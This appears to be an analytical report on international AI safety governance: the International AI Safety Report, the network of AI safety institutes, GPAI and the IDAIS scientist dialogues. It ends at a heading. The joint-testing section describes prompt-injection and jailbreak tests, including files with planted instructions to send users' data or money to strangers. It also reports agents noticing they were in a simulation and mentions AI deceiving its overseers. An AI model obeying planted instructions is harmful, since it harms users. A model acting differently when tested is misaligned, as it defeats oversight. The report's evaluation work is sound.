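In the Bletchley Declaration, governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, but they did not mention a report. The UK government announced one in a separate statement on the summit's second day, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The 29 countries and the EU represented at the summit, including the United States and China, agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and professor at the Université de Montréal, to chair it and promised to provide the secretariat.

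The statement required the writers to summarise existing research on frontier models rather than do their own, to publish before the next summit, and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The ban on recommendations probably made the commission easier to agree on, because a government could support the report without accepting any duty to act on its findings. It also makes the report's influence harder to test, since there is no advice that governments can be seen to follow or reject. Bengio accepts that the report informs policy and governments decide it. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview for the launch of the second edition, he said it was up to policymakers to act.

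### Who writes it and who has the last word

The UK government published the report's rules of procedure in February 2024 under the report's original name, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). According to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the International AI Safety Report was inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which scientists assess climate research for governments. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides the report's secretariat.

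The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, and the secretariat handles recruitment. The 2026 edition had a team of more than 30 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria led the writing. Most of the others work at universities, think tanks and research organisations, and none lists a frontier model developer as an employer.

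Outside specialists comment on early drafts. The writers then combine the chapters and send the whole draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and some companies and civil-society groups. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses. Thirty civil-society and research organisations also reviewed it, although five of these, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute, also employ one of the writers. The writers consider the comments and decide which to adopt.

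Governments give their views on the report through its advisory panel, to which each participating country nominates one person. The EU, the United Nations and the OECD also have seats. In the July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, about half of the national members held government posts, such as Canada's chief science adviser and France's national co-ordinator for AI. Brazil, China and India had nominated professors, and Japan had nominated a Sony executive. Members advise the chair and are expected to promote the findings in their own countries. Those who work in a ministry can take the findings directly to their colleagues there.

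The panel meets at least twice for each edition, with Bengio presiding. He and the secretariat try to bring members to a consensus, but if they fail, he decides, so the panel cannot veto any of the text. A member who still objects to the near-final version can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. This is slow and gives diplomats a chance to soften the wording, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily disown it. Bengio's writers can publish faster and more freely, but governments have much less of a stake in the result, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of those that supported it.

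### Editions and summits

| Version | Published | Next summit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 |
| Two "key updates" | October and November 2025 | None close by |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | New Delhi, week of 16 February 2026 |

The British government originally expected the first full edition by the end of 2024. It came out a few weeks late, but in time for the Paris summit. Two updates followed in the autumn of 2025 because AI was changing quickly. The October update covered new capabilities, and the November one covered safeguards and risk management.

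All three main versions of the report appeared within about two weeks of a summit. This timing helps publicity because journalists and ministers are already thinking about AI, but it makes influencing the summit's text difficult because diplomats have mostly negotiated it by then. Governments with an attentive panel member had an earlier chance to use the report, since members see drafts months before publication. If the report influenced any declaration, it probably did so through those drafts.

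### Disagreement and scope

The rules require the writers to state where experts agree and to explain why they disagree on other points. The 2026 edition, for example, describes it as plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply, and gives no single forecast. It draws on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

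Bengio also appointed advisers who disagree with one another. For the 2026 edition, they included Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and warns that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for arguing that such fears are exaggerated. Yann LeCun, who also shared the award, has dismissed the existential worries altogether and is not listed as an adviser. The writers found wide agreement on the core findings, but Bengio had chosen both the writers and the senior advisers.

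The best-documented dispute concerns scope. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the panel, told the Irish technology news site Silicon Republic in *'The stakes are high'* that Irish experts had objected to how early drafts treated human rights. The team in Britain addressed this in later drafts, and Susan Leavy, an Irish specialist in AI ethics, joined the core writing group. So a panel member's comments can change both the text and the choice of authors. The report has no footnote about the disagreement because the writers settled it before publication, and outsiders know of it only because Seoighe talked about it.

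The 2025 edition had grown well beyond the narrow scope that governments set at Bletchley. Computer Weekly reported that it covered the concentration of the AI market in a few companies, the environmental impact of data centres and "ghost work", the largely hidden labour, often in low-income countries, on which AI development relies. The 2026 edition is closer to the original scope. It focuses on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, though it keeps chapters on the labour market and human autonomy.

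Bengio said the change followed extensive consultation. He argued that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower report would complement the UN's new scientific panel on AI. He also co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The division of labour is sensible, but it partly undoes what the Irish experts had won, because Bengio and his colleagues now list human rights, along with fairness and privacy, among the broader concerns that other assessments cover.

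### The United States leaves the panel

The American government withdrew its support before the second edition. In July 2025 it still had a panel member, Abby Warren, a senior lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The panel still had 30 countries in the November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), but 29 in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The missing country was the United States. Bengio said the Americans had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their name to the final version.

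The Department of Commerce did not explain the decision. It may have objected to the content, or the administration may have wanted fewer international commitments, since the United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January. The second explanation does not fully fit, because the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration the same month the report came out. But the declaration consists of voluntary projects, whereas the report describes at length how the products of mostly American companies could cause harm.

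American experts and companies remained involved. Writers came from Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. China has a seat on the panel, but none of the 18 AI companies that reviewed the draft is Chinese. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was China's panel member in 2025, and the country remained on the panel for the 2026 edition. Two Tsinghua University professors were senior advisers, and one of the writers works for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing. Russia, which was not among the countries at Bletchley, has no seat on the panel.

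The American withdrawal could not block publication because governments do not approve the text. Under the IPCC's rules, one large country could have held up the summary for days or forced changes to it. The drawback is that the government with the most power over leading AI developers has no official connection to the findings.

### What the summit declarations say about it

The strongest official statement about the report came from the Seoul summit, when only the interim version existed. In the annex to their declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders, including the American president, said they intended to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". Ministers from a larger group met the next day, acknowledged the interim report and promised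 to work together on later ones, according to *DICT Philippines participates in AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an account of the Philippine delegation's part in the meeting.

The full edition received less attention in Paris, where signatories of the summit declaration praised the earlier summits but not the report, published twelve days before. Britain, the report's sponsor, did not sign, though Twycross (2025), a British minister, later told a member of the House of Lords that the government had agreed with much of the declaration.

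The New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not mention the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition had come out only about two weeks earlier. The signatories took note of or recognised nine voluntary projects, including a playbook on resilient infrastructure. They also said it was important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" more deeply, a subject the 2026 edition covers.

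The silence is more striking because the Indian government had welcomed the report. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, praised it in one of its forewords, singling out thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, of the kind that companies had made in Seoul. Neither idea appears in the declaration that his government negotiated. India may have left them out to secure the American signature, or because it had other priorities.

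### Signs of use

Many people have read the report or heard about it. Australia's Department of Industry summarised the findings for the Australian public in *International AI safety report 2026* and named the Australian contributors. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* describes the release of the 2026 edition at Daystar University in Kenya. Such publicity spreads knowledge of the report but does not commit a government to anything. A government decision based on the report would be much better evidence of its influence.

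Westminster Brief's *AI superintelligence* (2026) records an exchange in the British parliament on the day the report's second edition came out. A member of the House of Lords cited its finding that AI was improving faster than expected and asked whether the government would set up an expert commission on superintelligent AI. The minister replied that the government was taking an evidence-led approach and that its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) had recently run more than 30 tests of advanced models. The reply did not address the commission or the report. The report is of some use to politicians outside government who want to press ministers, but here the minister preferred to cite the government's own testing.

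In early March another member asked what role Britain plays in the international governance of AI safety. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Lloyd (2026), described the institute, its agreements with foreign partners and the international network it co-ordinates, but did not mention the report that the institute helps to produce. The omission is only weak evidence that the report has become a lower priority for the government, because ministers often answer such questions narrowly and the member had asked specifically about the institute's partnerships.

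A stronger argument for the report's influence is that some people who worked on it also helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with EU law. In 2024 the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the four groups drafting the code. Daniel Privitera, who later advised Bengio on planning the 2026 report, was a vice-chair of the same group, and Nuria Oliver, Spain's member of the advisory panel, co-chaired another. They brought what they knew from the report into a text with legal consequences. But they were already prominent experts, and the Commission might well have chosen them without the report.

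The evidence so far suggests that company policies have influenced the report more than the report has influenced them. Bengio and his colleagues discuss the companies' safety frameworks as examples of current practice, and the earliest of these are older than the interim report, so the companies did not get the idea from it. The report has probably made the idea familiar to officials in countries without a large AI developer, as Vaishnaw's foreword suggests.

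The report plausibly has a more diffuse influence, like the one participants in the July 2026 forum attributed to major scientific reports, because officials in dozens of countries have read it in draft. That influence is nearly impossible to trace, since a civil servant who learns something from the report has no reason to cite it.

### A temporary home in London

The British government still commissions the report and provides most of its staff. The secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute with which Bengio is affiliated. Britain therefore bears a large part of the cost. The British Crown owns the copyright. The experts on the panel are invited by their own governments.

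On its page for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the UK government promised to provide the secretariat only until countries agreed on a suitable long-term international home. Bengio was to stay on as chair for 2025. The second edition came out a year later with the same chair and host. The report has much more institutional structure than the summits, including written rules, a panel with fixed seats and a permanent staff, but nearly all of it depends on the UK government's continued interest. That government has since reorganised its departments. By September 2026, when the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent its letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) to the minister for AI, he had moved from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office and a broader department for business, science and trade.

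An edition for the Geneva summit in June 2027 seems to have no mandate yet. The Bletchley statement commissioned a report only for the next summit, though it mentioned keeping the shared understanding up to date. The countries at the New Delhi summit did not ask for another edition. Britain's commitment covers the secretariat but sets no date for a third edition.

Time is also short. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, a year before publication. On the same schedule, the writers would have had to start on a Geneva edition by about June 2026. A shorter update like the two in late 2025 would take less time and would not need a summit to commission it.

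## AI safety institutes and GPAI: technical work between summits

Two other bodies do technical work for governments between summits. In the network of AI safety institutes, government testing bodies run joint experiments, and one of them co-ordinates the rest. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) has formal members, a council of ministers and a permanent staff at the OECD. EU officials also use "GPAI" as an unrelated abbreviation for "general-purpose AI".

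### The launch in San Francisco

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced models and develops ways of measuring their risks. Britain set up the first in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. In May 2024 leaders at the Seoul summit signed a statement of intent on AI safety science. That November, institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) points out that Kenya is the only African member. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) affirms and builds on the Seoul statement, so the link between summit and network is unusually easy to document.

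The American government hosted the meeting, and its institute became the network's first chair. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, a fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency, describes the meeting. For two days, the members' experts worked with AI developers, academics, civil-society groups and scientists from governments outside the network on AI-generated content, model testing and risk assessment. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. About a third of it came from USAID, the American aid agency, which the next administration closed in 2025.

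Members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These criteria do not help a government decide how much risk is too much, the question ministers in Seoul had hoped to settle. The United States kept its most sensitive tests within its own government. Alongside the launch, it announced a taskforce of federal departments and agencies to test models for nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber risks.

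Some observers doubted from the start that the network would last. A week later, Hersey (2024) asked in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* whether co-operation would suffer because of worries about the American institute's future and Britain's apparent retreat from making developers hand over models for testing.

### Three joint tests

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Led by |
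|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14, in one of the three benchmarks | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Handling harmful requests; hacking | 10 | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Later in 2025 | Several open and closed models, names withheld | Agents facing fraud and data leaks; hacking | 9 | Singapore, United Kingdom |

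The first exercise was a pilot to check whether three institutes running the same test would get the same result. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean teams gave Meta's Llama model a set of school maths problems. All three teams first showed the model eight worked examples, and two of them used the same eight, yet their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams then shared their code, read one another's transcripts, and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long the model could write before being cut off. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

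The reading test produced a wider gap, which did not come from errors in the code. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and spent time refining their instructions, and they scored 82.7. Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3 with simpler instructions. If governments had set a limit at 80, the same model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the other two. Any common threshold for severe risk, like the ones the Seoul ministers planned, would therefore need an agreed testing method as well as an agreed number.

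For the second exercise, the institutes agreed on their instructions to the model before starting the hacking tests, which shortened the review afterwards, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The main strand examined whether safeguards that work in English also work in nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Another language model graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades.

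*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results a year later. People judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model. Japan's own run found a much larger gap on that point, with hidden or conflicting instructions getting past one model's safeguards 64 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26 per cent in English.

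The grading model was unreliable. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 19 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones, often because the tested model had opened with a warning and then given the harmful advice. One Korean reviewer also reversed a judgement after seeing the same answer again. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not work as a test, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada.

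Japan's team also noticed that reviewers could see the grading model's verdict before giving their own, and recommended hiding such information. In the third exercise, the organisers kept the two sets of grades apart, used two grading models instead of one, and asked reviewers to record whether an answer was comprehensible and consistent as well as whether it was safe.

That exercise tested AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with software tools. It was the largest test members had run together, according to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. Others made harmless requests, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger.

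*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two agents passed 46 and 23 per cent of the tasks on average. Those figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, agents broke down on about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. A few also noticed that they were in a simulation, so it is uncertain how they would behave outside one. The two grading models disagreed with human reviewers on 23 and 28 per cent of cases on average, and in most languages they were too lenient.

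Individual institutes also tried their own variations. The French team simplified the instructions for the grading model, which had been identifying each task's type even though the testers already knew it. South Korea's team changed the setting that controls how random a model's answers are and found no significant effect on safety. In the hacking strand, which Britain led with help from Australia and the EU, one model did worse as randomness increased, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could use produced almost no extra successes. But the agents encountered faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the results may understate their ability.

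Smaller groups of members have since run their own tests. South Korea and Singapore tested whether agents leak data during everyday office and customer-service tasks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports the results.

### A new name without "safety"

Both institutes that had led the pilot with Singapore changed direction in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February. Its mandate had moved twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). In June the American administration renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on helping American companies.

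Britain's new priorities fitted the network's hacking tests, which it continued to lead. The United States had led the first exercise and contributed analysis to the second, but it is not listed as a participant in the third. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* goes too far in concluding from the American withdrawal that the network's co-ordinating role is "increasingly nominal". The other members carried out their largest exercise without the Americans, and the American government did not leave the network. In February 2026 it announced the members' agreed testing principles in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

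Members confirmed the network's new name in San Diego in December 2025, at a meeting alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, and the United Kingdom became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade press noted the removal of "safety", as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*. The British and American institutes had dropped the same word earlier that year. A neutral name probably made it easier for American officials to stay in the network, though the members did not give this as a reason.

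The refocused network has produced more documents than tests. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight points on which members agreed, including that testers should state their purpose in advance, report uncertainty and take account of different languages and cultures. It also lists five questions on which they had not agreed. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that by July the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes had each published an answer to one of these questions. Singapore's paper covered testing whole AI systems, Canada's covered which information to share, and France's covered priorities when money is short.

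One of the two remaining questions is whether every test should be based on a "risk model", an explanation of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Governments would need a risk model to decide what test score should be the threshold for severe risk.

In July 2026 members met again in Seoul, alongside another research conference, and completed their first guidance document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for companies and governments. Consistent with the experience of the joint tests, it advises them to use the same scoring rules for every model, record each change to their instructions, and check automatic grades against human ones on a representative sample.

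The members also acknowledged their main source, a set of American guidelines called NIST AI 800-2. The US government had stopped joining the tests, but it supplied much of the groundwork for the network's first common guidance. This transfer of text from one technical body to another is well attested, though neither document is binding.

The guidance does not cover several kinds of test that matter most for severe risk: attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves most of the difficulties of testing agents to other publications. Members plan to focus on agents next, continuing work they began in the third exercise.

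The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* argues that the institutes should also deal with matters such as privacy, incident reporting and public oversight. But the members' narrow focus lets governments that disagree about regulation still agree on how to run a test.

### No power over companies

Members founded the network as a forum, without a treaty. The mission statement qualifies each of its four priorities (research, testing, guidance and inclusion) with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each member decides what to share. No member can oblige another to test a model, and the network has no authority over developers. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls the limits of safety institutes structural, because their influence depends on political backing and co-operation from industry.

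The first two joint tests used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Testing the most advanced models before their release is harder because their developers must agree to it. Britain has the best-funded institute in the world, but in September 2026 its access to new models looked insecure. The Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic had already withheld the latest version of its Mythos model without explaining why. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two such refusals by Anthropic within a month.

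The American government had reversed its request by 11 October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, which cited an article in the Telegraph. The episode lasted only weeks, but one member government had been able to block another member's testing, and nothing in the network's founding statement prevented it. Britain was the network's co-ordinator at the time.

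### Institutes outside the network

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but is not a member of the network. The network has still tested models in Chinese. Australia's team ran the Mandarin prompts in the second exercise, and Canada's team reviewed the Cantonese answers.

In February 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which acts as China's counterpart to AI safety institutes abroad. Yi Zeng, who held China's seat on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing. Staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to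 the report, along with an expert from the British Standards Institution.

That report's first recommendation is that countries co-ordinate their safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. The network has the same aim, and the Chinese and British authors agree closely with it on the technical question. But the report does not represent any government, and its contributors took part as outside experts. This contact resembles Track 2 dialogue more than membership in the network. It lets Chinese and Western specialists compare methods, but it does not put Chinese testers in the same exercise as the network's members, where they would have to share code and transcripts to find out why their scores differed.

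Some other large countries are also outside the network. India announced a safety institute in January 2025, but it was not yet operating when India hosted the New Delhi summit. In May 2026 the government was advertising for a director, and Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* complained in October that no Indian body was dedicated to testing the models on sale there. Germany is represented in the network through the EU and is now building its own institute. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council made the decision in June, after a public debate about whether criminals could use Anthropic's Mythos model against German banks. The government had not yet settled the institute's mandate or what should happen when its researchers discover a serious risk.

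*The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a civil-society proposal from early 2025, suggested membership of the network as one criterion for choosing future summit hosts. The first three hosts, Britain, South Korea and France, all belong to the network. The next two, India and Switzerland, do not, so since Paris no member has controlled a summit's agenda or the first draft of its declaration.

### GPAI and its council of ministers

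Governments founded GPAI in 2020, largely on the initiative of Canada and France, to bring AI researchers and policymakers together. In July 2024 its members and the OECD formed a single partnership under the GPAI name. Countries have to join formally, on the basis of the OECD's AI principles. OECD staff serve as the partnership's secretariat, and its expert community works through three centres, in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo.

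India's technology ministry hosted a meeting of the GPAI Council in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside the summit. In a statement (GPAI, 2026), the co-chairs, ministers Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea, welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members and reviewed the work programme. Singapore and South Korea also belong to the network of institutes, and Singapore's institute has led much of the network's testing. The two governments are therefore well placed to carry findings between GPAI and the network, though the co-chairs' statement mentions no joint work between them.

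GPAI's programme is far broader than the network's. The OECD secretariat tracks national AI policies, collects data on computing capacity and investment, analyses AI agents and is writing a policy toolkit for countries outside the partnership. It also maintains a catalogue of tools for checking whether AI is trustworthy. Members want it to improve the voluntary reporting system for the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, under which companies describe how they manage risks. That gives GPAI's work a direct use in an official process.

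The three expert centres run pilot projects, competitions and activities for young people. Their work is supposed to give ministers evidence and practical tools. GPAI's co-chairs praised it for bringing technical issues to policymakers' attention, but they did not name a law, budget or negotiating position that had changed as a result. Their statement is also a poor source on GPAI's influence because they lead it.

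### How the two designs held up

Changes in political attention have disrupted GPAI less. Its secretariat keeps the databases and reports going whoever chairs the council, and a new summit host can invite the ministers without redesigning the organisation. GPAI gave up some independence for this stability, because it now relies on the OECD's staff and principles. Its broad programme is easy for almost any government to support, but the breadth also makes it hard to say what would be lost if GPAI stopped.

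The network of AI safety institutes is more vulnerable than GPAI. Its first chair stopped participating actively within months, its new co-ordinator is a single government, and its membership has not grown since 2024. It survived because several members had built teams with their own work, and because testers could keep co-operating on a narrow technical subject after their governments had stopped agreeing about safety. The network has also produced more specific findings. For example, it found that small differences in method can change a score by five or ten points, and others can check this because the institutes published the scores and the reasons for the differences.

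Neither the AI safety institutes nor GPAI has clearly got a finding into a summit declaration. The institutes ran their first two tests partly to inform the Paris summit, and published a summary of the second on 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. The declaration contains nothing recognisable from the tests. The closest match came a year later in New Delhi, where leading AI companies promised to improve testing in more languages. The institutes' network had been working on multilingual testing since 2024, and members had planned to meet at the summit. But India has many languages and had its own reasons to ask for such a promise, so the overlap is weak evidence that the idea came from the institutes.

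GPAI has a somewhat better claim than the network to have influenced the New Delhi summit. Its members agreed to contribute to the Trusted AI Commons, the shared collection of tools and benchmarks that the summit's declaration promotes. The OECD already has a similar catalogue, so GPAI has material to supply. India belongs to GPAI and not to the network, which probably helped. However, the declaration itself includes none of the conclusions of GPAI's experts.

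The network's most important official assignment since its founding came from outside the summit series. The Paris Call of November 2026 relies on the institutes for its common testing framework, but of the network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed it. The Call's standard format for results may also be hard to settle, because in February the network's members and the AI companies they consulted could not agree on how flexible such a format should be.

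## Expert meetings that address governments: IDAIS, the Singapore Consensus and AI Safety Connect

Chinese testers are outside the network of AI safety institutes, and many scientists who study severe risks from AI have never worked for a government. Some of these experts try to reach officials through other meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together to write joint statements addressed to governments. The Singapore government convenes a conference whose participants agree on priorities for safety research. AI Safety Connect, a series of events that Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes started in 2025, is held alongside existing meetings of ministers and diplomats.

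### IDAIS: joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Four scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio, who would soon chair the International AI Safety Report; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). More than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October 2023. According to Tsinghua AIR, only some of them signed the meeting's statement.

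| Meeting | Hosts and partners | Reported contact with officials | Main requests to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Ditchley Foundation | None | Register and audit the most capable models; define red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Meeting with senior Chinese officials | Enforce five red lines |
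| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Policymakers joined on the second day | Prepare jointly for emergencies; require proof of safety |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Meeting with senior Chinese officials | Agree on red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None | Work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

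FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, ran the first IDAIS meeting and described it in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR.AI project, has run the rest. The organisers identify each meeting's hosts but not its donors or cost. Chinese institutions co-hosted both meetings in China.

The Ditchley signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require independent audits. They also asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budget on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. The full statement appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), dated 31 October, the day before the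 Bletchley Park summit opened. Several Chinese academics who attended the summit had signed the statement. But diplomats had probably settled the Bletchley Declaration by then, and it contains neither compulsory registration nor a spending target.

In Beijing the scientists spent the first day discussing risks and possible rules, and wrote a statement on red lines, things no AI system should be allowed to do. On the second day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm". It does not name the officials or mention any promise from them, and officials risk little by expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting.

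The companies' involvement is easier to trace. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and two months later his company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Lee's company joined the commitments later. Neither company had published a safety framework by late 2025.

IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), proposed an international body through which national safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. Before releasing a model above a set level of capability, a developer would have to make a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the model is safe. The signatories also called for research on verification, so that states could check safety claims made by developers and eventually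 by other states.

By this point the summits were also influencing the scientists. The signatories credited the Bletchley and Seoul summits with the creation of the AI safety institutes, and asked states to fund the institutes properly and keep holding summits. On the second day, a group of policymakers received the statement in person. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, joined the discussion and signed.

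The Shanghai meeting, from 22 to 25 July 2025, was about AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that participants presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. On 24 July, Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, also met Geoffrey Hinton and other experts in the city for the World AI Conference, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025).

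That conference produced a Chinese action plan on global AI governance with detailed safety proposals. AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* covered the plan alongside the scientists' statement. The scientists had finished their statement only days before, so it probably had little influence on the plan. Earlier contacts may have mattered more, since several Chinese signatories advise their government or work for bodies close to it. Two of the Shanghai signatories, for example, came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

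The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in both languages, is the most specific. Its signatories expected that within a year groups or individuals with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states used to have. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for such abilities, above which a developer would have to test a model and, if necessary, delay its release. They wanted the thresholds to be part of a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to co-ordinate.

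The organisers' accounts describe two meetings with senior Chinese officials and none with senior American ones. American scientists attend, and Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, signed in Venice and Shanghai, but the series seems to have better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. This matters because many of the requests, such as legal limits on releasing powerful models, would mainly affect American companies.

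### The Singapore Consensus

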